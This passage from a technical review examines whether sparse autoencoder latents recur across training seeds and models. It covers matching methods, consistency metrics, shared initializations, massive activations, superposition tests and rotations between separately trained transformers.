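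The main experiment used TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. This output is the 768-dimensional vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues had instead used the neuron activations inside the MLP. Every SAE trained on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order.

### Matching two dictionaries

Both SAEs read the same activation space, so Paulo and Belrose could pair latents by the cosines between their vectors. Like the strict method of Li and colleagues, theirs gives each latent a different partner and picks the assignment $\pi$ with the highest total,

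$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \cos\!\left(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder vectors of the two SAEs. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best $\pi$ exactly. It becomes expensive for large dictionaries. In an earlier blog post on this work, EleutherAI, the research group to which Paulo and Belrose belong, reported that one matching of 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

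Maximum-cosine matching is cheaper. It is the lenient method again, in which several latents can share the same nearest neighbour. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example with two latents per SAE:

| Decoder cosine | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Maximum-cosine matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, for an average similarity of 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm chooses 0.3 + 0.8 over 0.9 + 0.1 because the total is higher, so A1 gets a partner at 0.3 even though its similarity to B1 is 0.9. This seldom matters in practice. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbour, and that the share of matched latents was essentially the same with either method.

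They ran the matching twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. A latent's encoder vector determines which inputs activate it. The encoder and decoder vectors are identical at the start of training but can diverge. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

The matched pairs fell into two fairly distinct groups, one with high cosines and one with low. Pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the others. This 0.72 is unrelated to the median correlation of 0.72 from 2023. EleutherAI chose the threshold of 0.7 because it excluded over 99% of the latents for which the two matchings disagreed.

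A cosine of 0.7 may sound modest, but in 768 dimensions it is far above chance. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 here. The best of $n$ random directions therefore has a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 32{,}768}{768}} \approx 0.16$$

Real decoder vectors are not spread evenly over all directions, so chance matches between them might be closer than this. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with SAEs on Pythia-70m. They rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves the arrangement of its vectors but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No match then reached 0.7. (The rotation also turns the dictionary away from the directions that the model uses most, so it may still understate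 chance.)

More convincingly, the latents that matched at a cosine of 0.7 without the rotation also fired on the same tokens as their matches, so a match at that level is rarely an accident. The median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its best match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for its second-best match.

### How many latents recur

Under this rule, the two Pythia SAEs shared 42% of their latents, according to both the Paulo and Belrose preprint of January 2025 and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. EleutherAI's blog post gives 53% for what appears to be the same setup and rule, and the paper does not explain the difference.

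Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the same model. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being unmatched in each comparison, independently of the others, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would be unmatched in all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and a power law with a constant floor fitted the decline significantly better than one without. This suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many SAEs were trained, although nine SAEs is a small sample to extrapolate from.

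Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study, shared only 30% of their latents. Model size may not be the reason for the low overlap, because these SAEs were also four times as wide as those trained on Pythia, and wider SAEs overlapped less even on the same model. A higher $k$, the number of latents active at a time, also reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

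Lim and colleagues independently found the same effects of $k$ and training length. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents for each value of $k$ and called a latent stable if its best decoder cosine was at least 0.7 in both of the other SAEs. After a billion tokens, the results were:

| $k$ | Stable latents | Latents that fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 97% |
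| 128 | 56% | 89% |
| 256 | 3% | 21% |

Inactive latents explain part of the collapse at $k = 256$, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. Training length had a large effect at $k = 64$. Excluding latents that matched in only one of the other two SAEs, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. The SAEs in the Pythia-160M experiment trained for eight times as long as the billion-token runs, so short training is unlikely to explain the 42%.

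Overlap also depends on the activation function. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. The same was true of Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Earlier studies used smaller ReLU dictionaries, which helps explain why they reported that over 90% of latents recurred on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose suspect that TopK adds to the seed dependence because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the input can push one latent out of the top $k$ and let another in.

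The 42% may overestimate how well two research groups would reproduce each other's latents. All the SAEs in these experiments trained on the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think probably makes latents easier to match.

### Latents without a counterpart

To test whether the unshared latents are just noise, Paulo and Belrose had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a short explanation of each latent from 40 examples of text that activated it. The model then read 200 passages, half of which activated the latent, and tried to identify that half using only the explanation. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and the middle half of the scores fell between 0.62 and 0.80.

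Latents that recurred in more SAEs had higher explanation scores on average, but many found in only one SAE also scored well. One latent, whose explanation scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine of 0.10 and seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words. Another latent, whose explanation scored 0.91, responded to "the" and other common words in legal language. Its partner had a cosine of 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose selected these examples because they combined high explanation scores with low cosines, but most latents with low cosines had low or average explanation scores.

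A single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable features that an SAE trained from another seed would find. It is hard to tell how many, because an SAE that seems to lack a feature may cover the same text with several narrower latents, as happened with base64. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

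### An average of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reply that the right choices in training can prevent much of this disagreement. They want researchers to report consistency routinely, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. As a measure, they propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC,

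$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\!\left(a_i,\, a'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

where $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the decoder vectors of two SAEs with $n$ latents each, and the Hungarian algorithm again finds $\pi$. Despite its name, the measure is an average of cosines, not of activation correlations. It ignores the encoder and has no threshold.

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the residual streams of Pythia-160M (16,384 latents) and Gemma-2-2B (65,536 latents). The table shows five of them. BatchTopK is like TopK, but the number of active latents can vary between tokens as long as the average over a batch is $k$. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

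| Type of SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK, they tried six values of $k$ from 20 to 640. On Pythia, $k = 20$ scored highest, which fits the earlier finding that consistency falls as $k$ rises.

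The average cosine and the share of pairs above a threshold can describe the same two dictionaries very differently. Suppose 42% of matched pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest have 0.35. The average is 0.60, and 42% of pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair instead had a cosine of 0.65, the average would rise to 0.65, but no pair would pass. Two unrelated dictionaries would share 0% of their latents but still have an average cosine of around 0.15 on Pythia, because even random directions have a best match with a cosine of about that size.

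The published figures allow a rough conversion between the share of shared latents and the average cosine. In the experiment with 42% shared latents, at least 42% of the pairs must belong to the group with an average cosine of 0.72, and the others average 0.33, so the overall average must be between 0.49 and 0.72. Song and colleagues report that 83% of the pairs in one comparison of Pythia TopK SAEs had a cosine above 0.58. Given the average of 0.82 and the counts in the lower ranges, between 54% and 83% of the pairs must exceed 0.7. These SAEs were therefore probably more consistent than those of Paulo and Belrose, although applying the encoder requirement would lower the share somewhat. Song and colleagues' dictionaries were half as wide, and they had chosen $k$ for consistency.

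No such conversions are needed for *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which reports the average maximum cosine, the share of latents whose maximum cosine is above 0.7, and the share that also passes the stricter encoder-and-decoder rule.

Song and colleagues also checked whether matched latents with a higher cosine respond to more similar things. They sorted the pairs by cosine, generated an explanation for each latent and had GPT-4.1 rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, those between 0.34 and 0.58 scored 4.1, and those in the lowest range scored 1.7. These averages are approximate because GPT-4.1 rated only 20 pairs in each range, but they support a threshold near 0.7.

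The ranking of SAE types is harder to reconcile with the earlier study, which found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones. Unused latents may explain part of the difference, because PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary and Song and colleagues note that their ReLU SAEs had more latents that rarely or never fired. If unused latents scored 0.15 and the rest matched as well as the TopK SAE's latents, about half of the ReLU dictionary would have to be unused to bring its average down to 0.47. The studies also used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, so it isn't yet clear which type is more consistent in general.

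Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to favour TopK. If every activation vector is an exact combination of $k$ dictionary vectors, different combinations never produce the same vector, and the data are varied enough, then only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its vectors. But this theorem assumes a particular set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples. For $n = 16{,}384$ and $k = 20$, that is about $10^{133}$, whereas the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Song and colleagues therefore treat high scores on real models as evidence of approximate consistency, not as confirmation of the theorem.

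Their experiments with artificial data also show why good latents can still have low consistency. When the data had 80 true features and the SAEs had 160 latents, the latents that best matched the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with them, but the PW-MCC between two such SAEs was only 0.77. Each SAE found nearly all the features, but because it had twice as many latents as it needed, it also learned several good versions of some features, and these versions differed between seeds.

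### Why 30% does not contradict 0.72

At first sight, the results of 2023 and 2025 are hard to fit together. Retraining only the SAE should make agreement easier than retraining the transformer as well, yet only 30% of latents recurred on Llama 3 8B. However, the experiments also differ in almost every other respect:

| | Bricken and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose |
|---|---|---|
| What they retrained | transformer and SAE | SAE only |
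| Model | one-layer transformer | Llama 3 8B |
| SAE | ReLU with L1 penalty, 4,096 latents | TopK, 131,000 latents |
| What they compared | activations on the same text | encoder and decoder vectors |
| Matching | best match, partners can repeat | one-to-one, same partner in two matchings |
| Result | median correlation of 0.72 | 30% of latents pass the rule |

The 0.72 from 2023 is a median correlation, whereas the 42% on Pythia is a share of latents. A threshold of 0.7 would have passed only slightly more than half of the latents in 2023, so the two results are much closer than they look.

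Activation correlations and decoder cosines also measure different things. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that decoder cosine and a close relative of activation correlation can vary independently, even between SAEs that reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, suppose base64 text has a single direction in a model. One SAE might have a latent with that direction that fires on letters, and another might have a latent with the same direction that fires on digits. Their decoder cosine would be 1, but they would never fire together.

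Latents can also fire on the same tokens but have different decoder directions. This can happen if two features with perpendicular directions always occur together with equal strength. If each SAE has a latent for each feature, the latent for one feature in SAE A fires on exactly the same tokens as the latent for the other feature in SAE B, although their decoder cosine is 0.

Real latents are less extreme. Lim and colleagues found that latents matching by decoder cosine usually match by activation as well. But a latent with a poor decoder match may still have a good activation match, which would help explain why, for retrained SAEs on Pythia-160M, one study found an average best correlation of 0.806 and another found that only 42% of latents were shared.

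Using wide TopK dictionaries on Llama probably also lowered the overlap found there, since larger dictionaries and TopK each reduced overlap in the same study. These results don't directly measure the gap between features and neurons, because retraining only the SAE leaves the neurons unchanged.

### SAEs with the same starting weights

Two SAEs can also match well only because they had the same initialization. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a widely used collection of JumpReLU SAEs for all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The team at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between neighbouring layers of these models, and had found good matches. Paulo and Belrose think those matches probably depend on the shared seed.

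A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a latent starts with the same decoder vector $u$ of length 1 in two SAEs, and that training adds a change of length $r$ in each. If the changes are perpendicular to $u$ and to each other, the final cosine is

$$\frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

At $r = 0.65$, the cosine is still 0.70, so the two latents would pass the threshold even though training had moved them in unrelated directions.

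*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) shows the effect in practice. It examines archetypal SAEs, which constrain their decoder vectors to stay close to the data and are supposed to be more stable as a result. Their starting vectors come from a k-means clustering of the activations, so they begin in the same place in every run. To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared starting point, the researchers started ordinary TopK SAEs from the same cluster centres without the constraint. The table gives the mismatch between runs after Hungarian matching, where lower is better. DINOv2 is a vision model.

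| | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAEs with a shared start were much more stable than the archetypal ones, so the archetypal constraint cannot be producing the stability. A shared start helps anyone who wants the same latents each time, but the latents' agreement then doesn't show that they would recur in independent runs.

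### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. Researchers call these massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, largely because of massive activations.

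A TopK SAE can reconstruct such a direction in many ways. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $c$ the size of the activation along it. One latent with decoder vector $v$ and activation $c$ is enough. But with any direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$, two latents do just as well:

$$c\,v = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The $u$ parts cancel. An SAE with a different seed might use another perpendicular direction $u'$. If $u'$ is also perpendicular to $u$, the cosine between $(v+u)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v+u')/\sqrt{2}$ is only 0.5, so the latents don't match. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. Each SAE had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active latents, and at most 2.6% of the tiles in any model recurred in another run.

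Tiles affect the overall share of recurring latents mainly because they also seem unusually important. The usual test of importance sets a latent to zero and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Removing one tile leaves the $u$ part of the other uncancelled, which can make the predictions much worse. In five of the models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all active latents. A researcher who studied only the most important latents would therefore have picked some of the least reproducible ones.

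An L1 penalty discourages tiles, because the two latents above activate by a total of $\sqrt{2}\,c$, compared with $c$ for the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. ReLU SAEs, which already have the penalty, reached 95% to 100% in all eight models tested. This supports the finding that ReLU SAEs are more consistent, but only for the most important latents.

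Massive activations can bias a comparison of activations in the opposite direction, toward recurrence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tiles fire almost exclusively on the beginning-of-text marker. Two latents that fire only there should correlate strongly whatever their decoder vectors are. Many of the tiles would therefore count as recurring under activation correlation but as unmatched under decoder cosine.

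For the same reason, a nearly perfect score for explained variance doesn't show that an SAE has captured most of what a layer represents. The SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the 50 most important latents then recurred. But the share for the whole dictionary remained between 44% and 68%, so massive activations do not explain why so many ordinary latents fail to recur.

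## Does superposition explain the gap? Tests of 2025 and 2026

As the four-feature example showed, two training runs could learn the same features and still have poorly matching neurons, if each run spreads the features over its neurons differently. If so, separating the features should reveal agreement that comparing neurons misses. Two papers with several authors in common tested this prediction in 2025 and 2026. The prediction holds up well in toy models whose true features the researchers knew, but less clearly in real networks. In some of those tests, the units that matched worse than the latents were not neurons in the strict sense, and a simple rotation could explain the result as well as superposition.

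### Toy models with 64 known features

Longon and colleagues began with networks small enough to check directly. Each one compresses 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then tries to rebuild them:

$$\hat{z} = W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}z) + b$$

Every feature is zero 90% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. An error on the most important feature counts about nine times as much as one on the least important. Each size has two models, trained from different seeds.

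The weights $W$ show which features each neuron carries, so the first half of the hypothesis can be tested without an SAE. Longon and colleagues compared how each model's neurons mixed the features that both models represented. Almost every neuron's best match in the other model scored below 0.5, so the two runs had mixed the same features into their neurons differently.

They then trained a TopK SAE with 64 latents on each model and compared the latents by soft matching, which extends one-to-one pairing to sets of different sizes. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ of the first network and unit $j$ of the second, and the networks have $N_a$ and $N_b$ units, the score is

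$$\max_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_a}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_b}$$

Soft matching divides a weight of $1/N_a$ from each unit in the first network among units in the second, each of which must receive a total of $1/N_b$. When the networks are the same size, the score is the average correlation of the best one-to-one pairing. If the first network has two units and the second has four, each unit in the first has enough weight for two partners. Because soft matching must use every unit in both networks, a useless unit in the second can lower the score, whereas the lenient method behind the 0.72 and 0.46 can leave that unit unmatched.

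In models with 16 and 32 neurons, latents matched much better than neurons did. With 32, both models represented nearly all the features, and the score for latents approached 1. But with 8 neurons, latents matched worse than neurons did. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two smallest models had too few features in common.

A rough calculation supports this. When each feature is active 10% of the time, the compressed-sensing expression $k\ln(n/k)$ gives about 0.23 neurons per feature, so 8 neurons could represent about 35 recoverable features and 16 could represent about 70. The true constant may differ, but only the smallest models would have to leave out many of the 64 features, and many latents in their SAEs would have nothing to represent.

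The latents were sparser and more numerous than the neurons, and either difference might raise the score. As a control, Longon and colleagues matched the trained latents of one model with those of a randomly initialised SAE on the other. The paper plots this control but doesn't discuss it. More direct evidence is that the true feature values correlated better with latents than with neurons at all three sizes. But the SAEs had an advantage they would lack on a real network, because the researchers could give them the right number of latents.

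### Results on two image networks

To test real networks, Longon and colleagues trained two copies each of a convolutional network (ResNet50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer and a late layer of every copy, then compared the copies on 50,000 images.

| Network | Layer | Original units | Effect of using latents on soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | middle | channels that feed into a ReLU | lower |
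| ResNet50 | late | channels that feed into a ReLU | higher |
| ViT-B/16 | middle | coordinates of the MLP's output | higher |
| ViT-B/16 | late | coordinates of the MLP's output | higher, by a larger amount |

They suggest that late layers have more complex and sparser features, which are better suited to superposition. In the middle of ResNet50, the features may already be fairly separate, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. It also implies that neurons in the middle layer should match fairly well without an SAE, but in AlexNet, an older convolutional network, the middle layers had some of the worst matches.

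### Why regression and CKA also understate agreement

One might hope to avoid the problem by using a measure that doesn't depend on single neurons. Liu and colleagues show why this isn't enough. Suppose a network stores $n$ uncorrelated features of equal variance in $m$ neurons, with $m < n$, so that its activations are $y = Az$. The similarity between its activations on inputs $i$ and $j$ is

$$y_i^{\top}y_j = z_i^{\top}A^{\top}A\,z_j = z_i^{\top}G\,z_j, \qquad G = A^{\top}A$$

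The diagonal of $G$ records how strongly the network represents each feature, and the other entries record how much pairs of features overlap. If $G$ were the identity matrix, the network's representations of two inputs would be similar exactly when the inputs had similar features. But $G$ has rank at most $m$, so it can't be the identity when there are more features than neurons.

CKA compares these similarities across two networks. Over many inputs, the average of $zz^{\top}$ approaches the identity matrix, so the features drop out of the formula:

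$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

RSA has the same limit, at least in the version that Liu and colleagues analyse. Both scores therefore depend on how each network arranges its features, even when the features are identical. If each network has $m$ neurons and mixes the same $n$ features independently with normally distributed weights, the expected score is about $m/(m+n+1)$, or 0.11 for 512 neurons and 4,096 features.

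Linear regression has a similar limit, even though it can recombine neurons. Network A's 512 neurons carry 512 mixtures of the 4,096 features, and Network B's neurons carry 512 different ones. A linear map from A can only produce combinations of A's mixtures. If the mixing is random, the regression is expected to predict a share $m/n$, or 0.125, of B's variance. The individual features may still be recoverable from A, but only by a nonlinear method that uses their sparsity.

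These measures can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Two networks with 200 neurons each and the same 1,000 features have an expected CKA score of 0.17. Two networks with 400 neurons each that share only 70% of their 1,000 features would score 0.20, because they compress their features less. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they varied the size of one network in simulations.

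They also tested whether the features were recoverable in practice. In one experiment, they trained the mixing matrix together with a decoder that had access to the true features. In another, they trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the neurons alone. Features recovered by the first method predicted the other network's neurons almost perfectly until the number of neurons fell below the compressed-sensing threshold. The ordinary SAEs did somewhat worse, but still much better than the raw neurons. These SAEs were given the correct number of latents, as in the earlier toy models, and also the correct $k$.

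### How independently do networks mix their features?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that independent mixing is the worst case, and it seems too pessimistic for real neurons. If two networks mixed 4,096 equally strong features at random, the correlation between two neurons would have a standard deviation of 1/64, and the best of 512 candidates would reach only about 0.06. The median for neurons in 2023 was 0.46. This may be because real neurons each carry a few dominant features, or because different runs arrange their features in partly similar ways.

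There is some evidence that different networks arrange their features similarly. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues studied pairs of SAE features that have unrelated meanings but interfere with each other inside a model. Some of these pairs interfere in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, which were developed separately. If every network arranged its features arbitrarily, such shared pairs should be rare. However, two features that seem unrelated to a person might occur in similar contexts, which could lead both models to store them in similar directions.

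Liu and colleagues also suggest that larger models look more alike on whole-layer measures because they compress their features less. That explanation doesn't extend easily to single neurons, since the share of neurons that match falls as language models grow. It could still be correct if larger models also learn many more features.

### Are latents better predictors, or just more numerous?

Latents outnumber neurons, and extra predictors can improve a regression, but the number of latents can't be the whole explanation. A regression on neurons can already form any linear mixture of them, so latents that were only linear mixtures would add nothing. Any real advantage must come from the nonlinearity in the SAE's encoder.

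A nonlinearity can improve prediction without superposition, though. Suppose one network has a single neuron with the value $x$, distributed symmetrically around zero, and another has a single neuron with the value $|x|$. Their correlation is 0, so linear regression can't predict the second from the first. But two latents, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, add up to $|x|$ and so predict it perfectly, even though nothing is in superposition in either network.

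A good control therefore needs the same number of latents and the same nonlinearity, but no training. Longon and colleagues used random SAEs that meet this requirement, for both soft matching and regression. Latents from one seed generally predicted the other seed's original units better than the first seed's original units did. Latents also predicted human brain responses to photographs better than raw activations did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for ViT-B/16.

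Predicting one network's latents from the other's gave lower scores than predicting between the original units, except in the toy models with 32 neurons. Longon and colleagues attribute this to the combined errors of two imperfect SAEs and to redundant latents. If the SAEs had recovered the same features in both networks, these predictions should have been the easiest.

Liu and colleagues compared far more networks, using 630 pairs of layers from pretrained DINO and CLIP vision models. For each pair, they trained two TopK SAEs jointly, with a shared set of latents and the loss

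$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j \in \{a,b\}} \left\lVert y_i - D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}(E_j y_j)\right\rVert^2$$

where $E_j$ encodes the activations of model $j$ and $D_i$ decodes latents into the activations of model $i$. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar design. In most comparisons, A's latents predicted B's activations better than A's raw activations did, on images that had played no part in training.

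This result is hard to interpret because, when $i$ and $j$ differ, the loss trains A's latents to reconstruct B's activations, which is almost the same task as the test. The regression from A's raw activations was also fitted to B, but it was linear, whereas the encoder could learn nonlinear functions of A that help predict B. A small neural network trained to predict B from A would probably also do better than linear regression, whether or not either model used superposition.

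The SAEs also had twice as many latents as the layer had coordinates, and the paper reports no untrained SAE as a control for the pretrained models. Its positive control used SAE reconstructions as targets in place of the real activations. Reconstructions are built as sums of sparse latents, so the theory should apply to them, and latents again usually predicted better. This shows that real activations behave as the theory would predict, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation. Separately trained SAEs would be a much stronger test.

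### Why the residual stream can rotate but neurons cannot

The ViT-B/16 results have another possible explanation. For that comparison, Longon and colleagues used the MLP's output, which the model adds to the residual stream, so the units were not neurons.

As with word embeddings, a transformer can rotate its whole residual stream without changing what it computes. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $R^{\top}R = I$. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, and adjust every matrix that reads from it by $R^{\top}$. An MLP then receives

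$$(W_{\mathrm{in}}R^{\top})(Rx) = W_{\mathrm{in}}x$$

Its neurons get the same inputs as before, so the model gives the same output. (The rescaling before each layer causes no difficulty if it depends only on the length of the vector.)

The same trick fails inside the MLP. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, and so output 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 90 degrees, they become 1 and 1, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. Rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number are the only changes of this kind that we can always reverse after the ReLU without altering the output. Neither affects a search for the best-correlated neuron.

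Two runs can therefore have residual streams with unrelated orientations just because they started from different random weights. If a model represented 768 uncorrelated features along 768 orthogonal directions, it would have no superposition. Yet after a random rotation, the best match for a typical coordinate would have a correlation of only about 0.13, while a perfect SAE would still find latents that match at 1.0.

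The latents in ViT-B/16 could therefore match better because of a rotation alone. Only the ResNet50 comparisons used units with their own nonlinearity, and those results went in opposite directions at the two layers. The objection doesn't apply to regression, which gives the same result if either set of activations is rotated.

Trained transformers may not use this freedom fully. Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts each weight's step size separately, which can favour some coordinates over others. Massive activations also occur in only a few coordinates, which would be surprising if all directions were equivalent.

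### Do separate runs differ by a random rotation?

McCann (2026) makes the much stronger claim, in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, that separately trained transformers of the same design compute the same function in residual streams that differ by an essentially random rotation. McCann, an independent researcher, also summarised the work in a LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*.

He studied two kinds of model. One is a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that takes sequences of brackets and outputs their type, their nesting depth and whether the sequence is valid. The other is Pythia-70m, for which he used nine training runs with different seeds. Van der Wal (2025) and six co-authors had released nine new runs at each of five Pythia sizes for this kind of research.

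McCann trained an SAE on the residual stream of one run and applied it to the activations of another. It reconstructed them badly, often with negative explained variance, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. A reconstruction that varies as much as the activations but is unrelated to them would have an explained variance of −1.

He then looked for the rotation that best aligned the two runs. If the rows of $A_0$ and $A_N$ are the centred activations of the two models on the same tokens, this is the orthogonal Procrustes problem,

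$$R = \arg\min_{O^{\top}O = I} \lVert A_N O - A_0\rVert_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A singular value decomposition solves it directly: if $A_N^{\top}A_0 = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, then $R = UV^{\top}$. McCann rotated the second model's activations by $R$ and applied the first model's SAE again.

| | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, no rotation | negative at every internal position | −2.11 to 0.75 |
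| Explained variance, after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of $R$ from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 31.99 |
| Distance expected for a random rotation | 11.31 | 32.00 |
| Correlation of each latent's activations, no rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of each latent's activations, after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The ranges cover different positions in the model. The bracket model's runs in the table shared fixed input and output weights, which may be why their rotations were somewhat smaller than random rotations. Five further runs without shared weights gave similar results.

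The recovery in explained variance is less impressive than it looks, because the bracket model's SAE also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. McCann uses this result to show how badly the unrotated transfer fails, but it also shows that an SAE can score almost as well on data with none of the model's features as it did after rotation. A few high-variance directions can dominate explained variance, so aligning those directions may be enough for a high score.

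The correlations of individual latents are more informative. They compare a latent's activations on the original model with its activations on the rotated one. Rotation clearly helps, but on Pythia-70m the averages reach only 0.25 to 0.44. Depending on the position, between 15% and 51% of latents exceed 0.5. When researchers trained separate SAEs on two runs of Pythia-160M and searched for the best match, the average was 0.725. The model and matching method differ, but one rotation doesn't seem to capture all the correspondence found with separate SAEs. McCann also concludes that rotation doesn't account for all of the difference between runs.

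The evidence that $R$ is random is also weaker than it looks. The distance from the identity is $\sqrt{2d - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(R)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, so a value close to $\sqrt{2d}$ shows only that the diagonal entries of $R$ add up to about zero. McCann also found that the angles of $R$'s eigenvalues follow the distribution expected for a uniformly random rotation, with a p-value of 1.000. But a relabelling that shifts every coordinate one place, with the last moving to the front, would also have a distance of $\sqrt{2d}$ and almost perfectly even angles. McCann checked that $R$ isn't close to any relabelling, but other structured rotations could pass these tests. The p-value is not especially strong evidence, because the test assumes independent values and the eigenvalues of a random rotation tend to spread out evenly.

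If a rotation preserves the features, it should also make an intervention built for one run work in another. McCann built three steering vectors for one Pythia run. These are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Without a rotation, the vectors changed the predictions of other runs 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the original run. He recommends rotating the vectors first and predicts that this will help, but he had not tested it when he wrote the post.

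McCann found a rotation between two checkpoints of the same run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. An SAE transferred between them had an explained variance of −0.86 before alignment and 0.73 after. The rotation was about half as far from the identity as the rotations between runs. He calls this the most doubtful part of the study because it comes from one layer of one run.

### Decoder cosines that are too high

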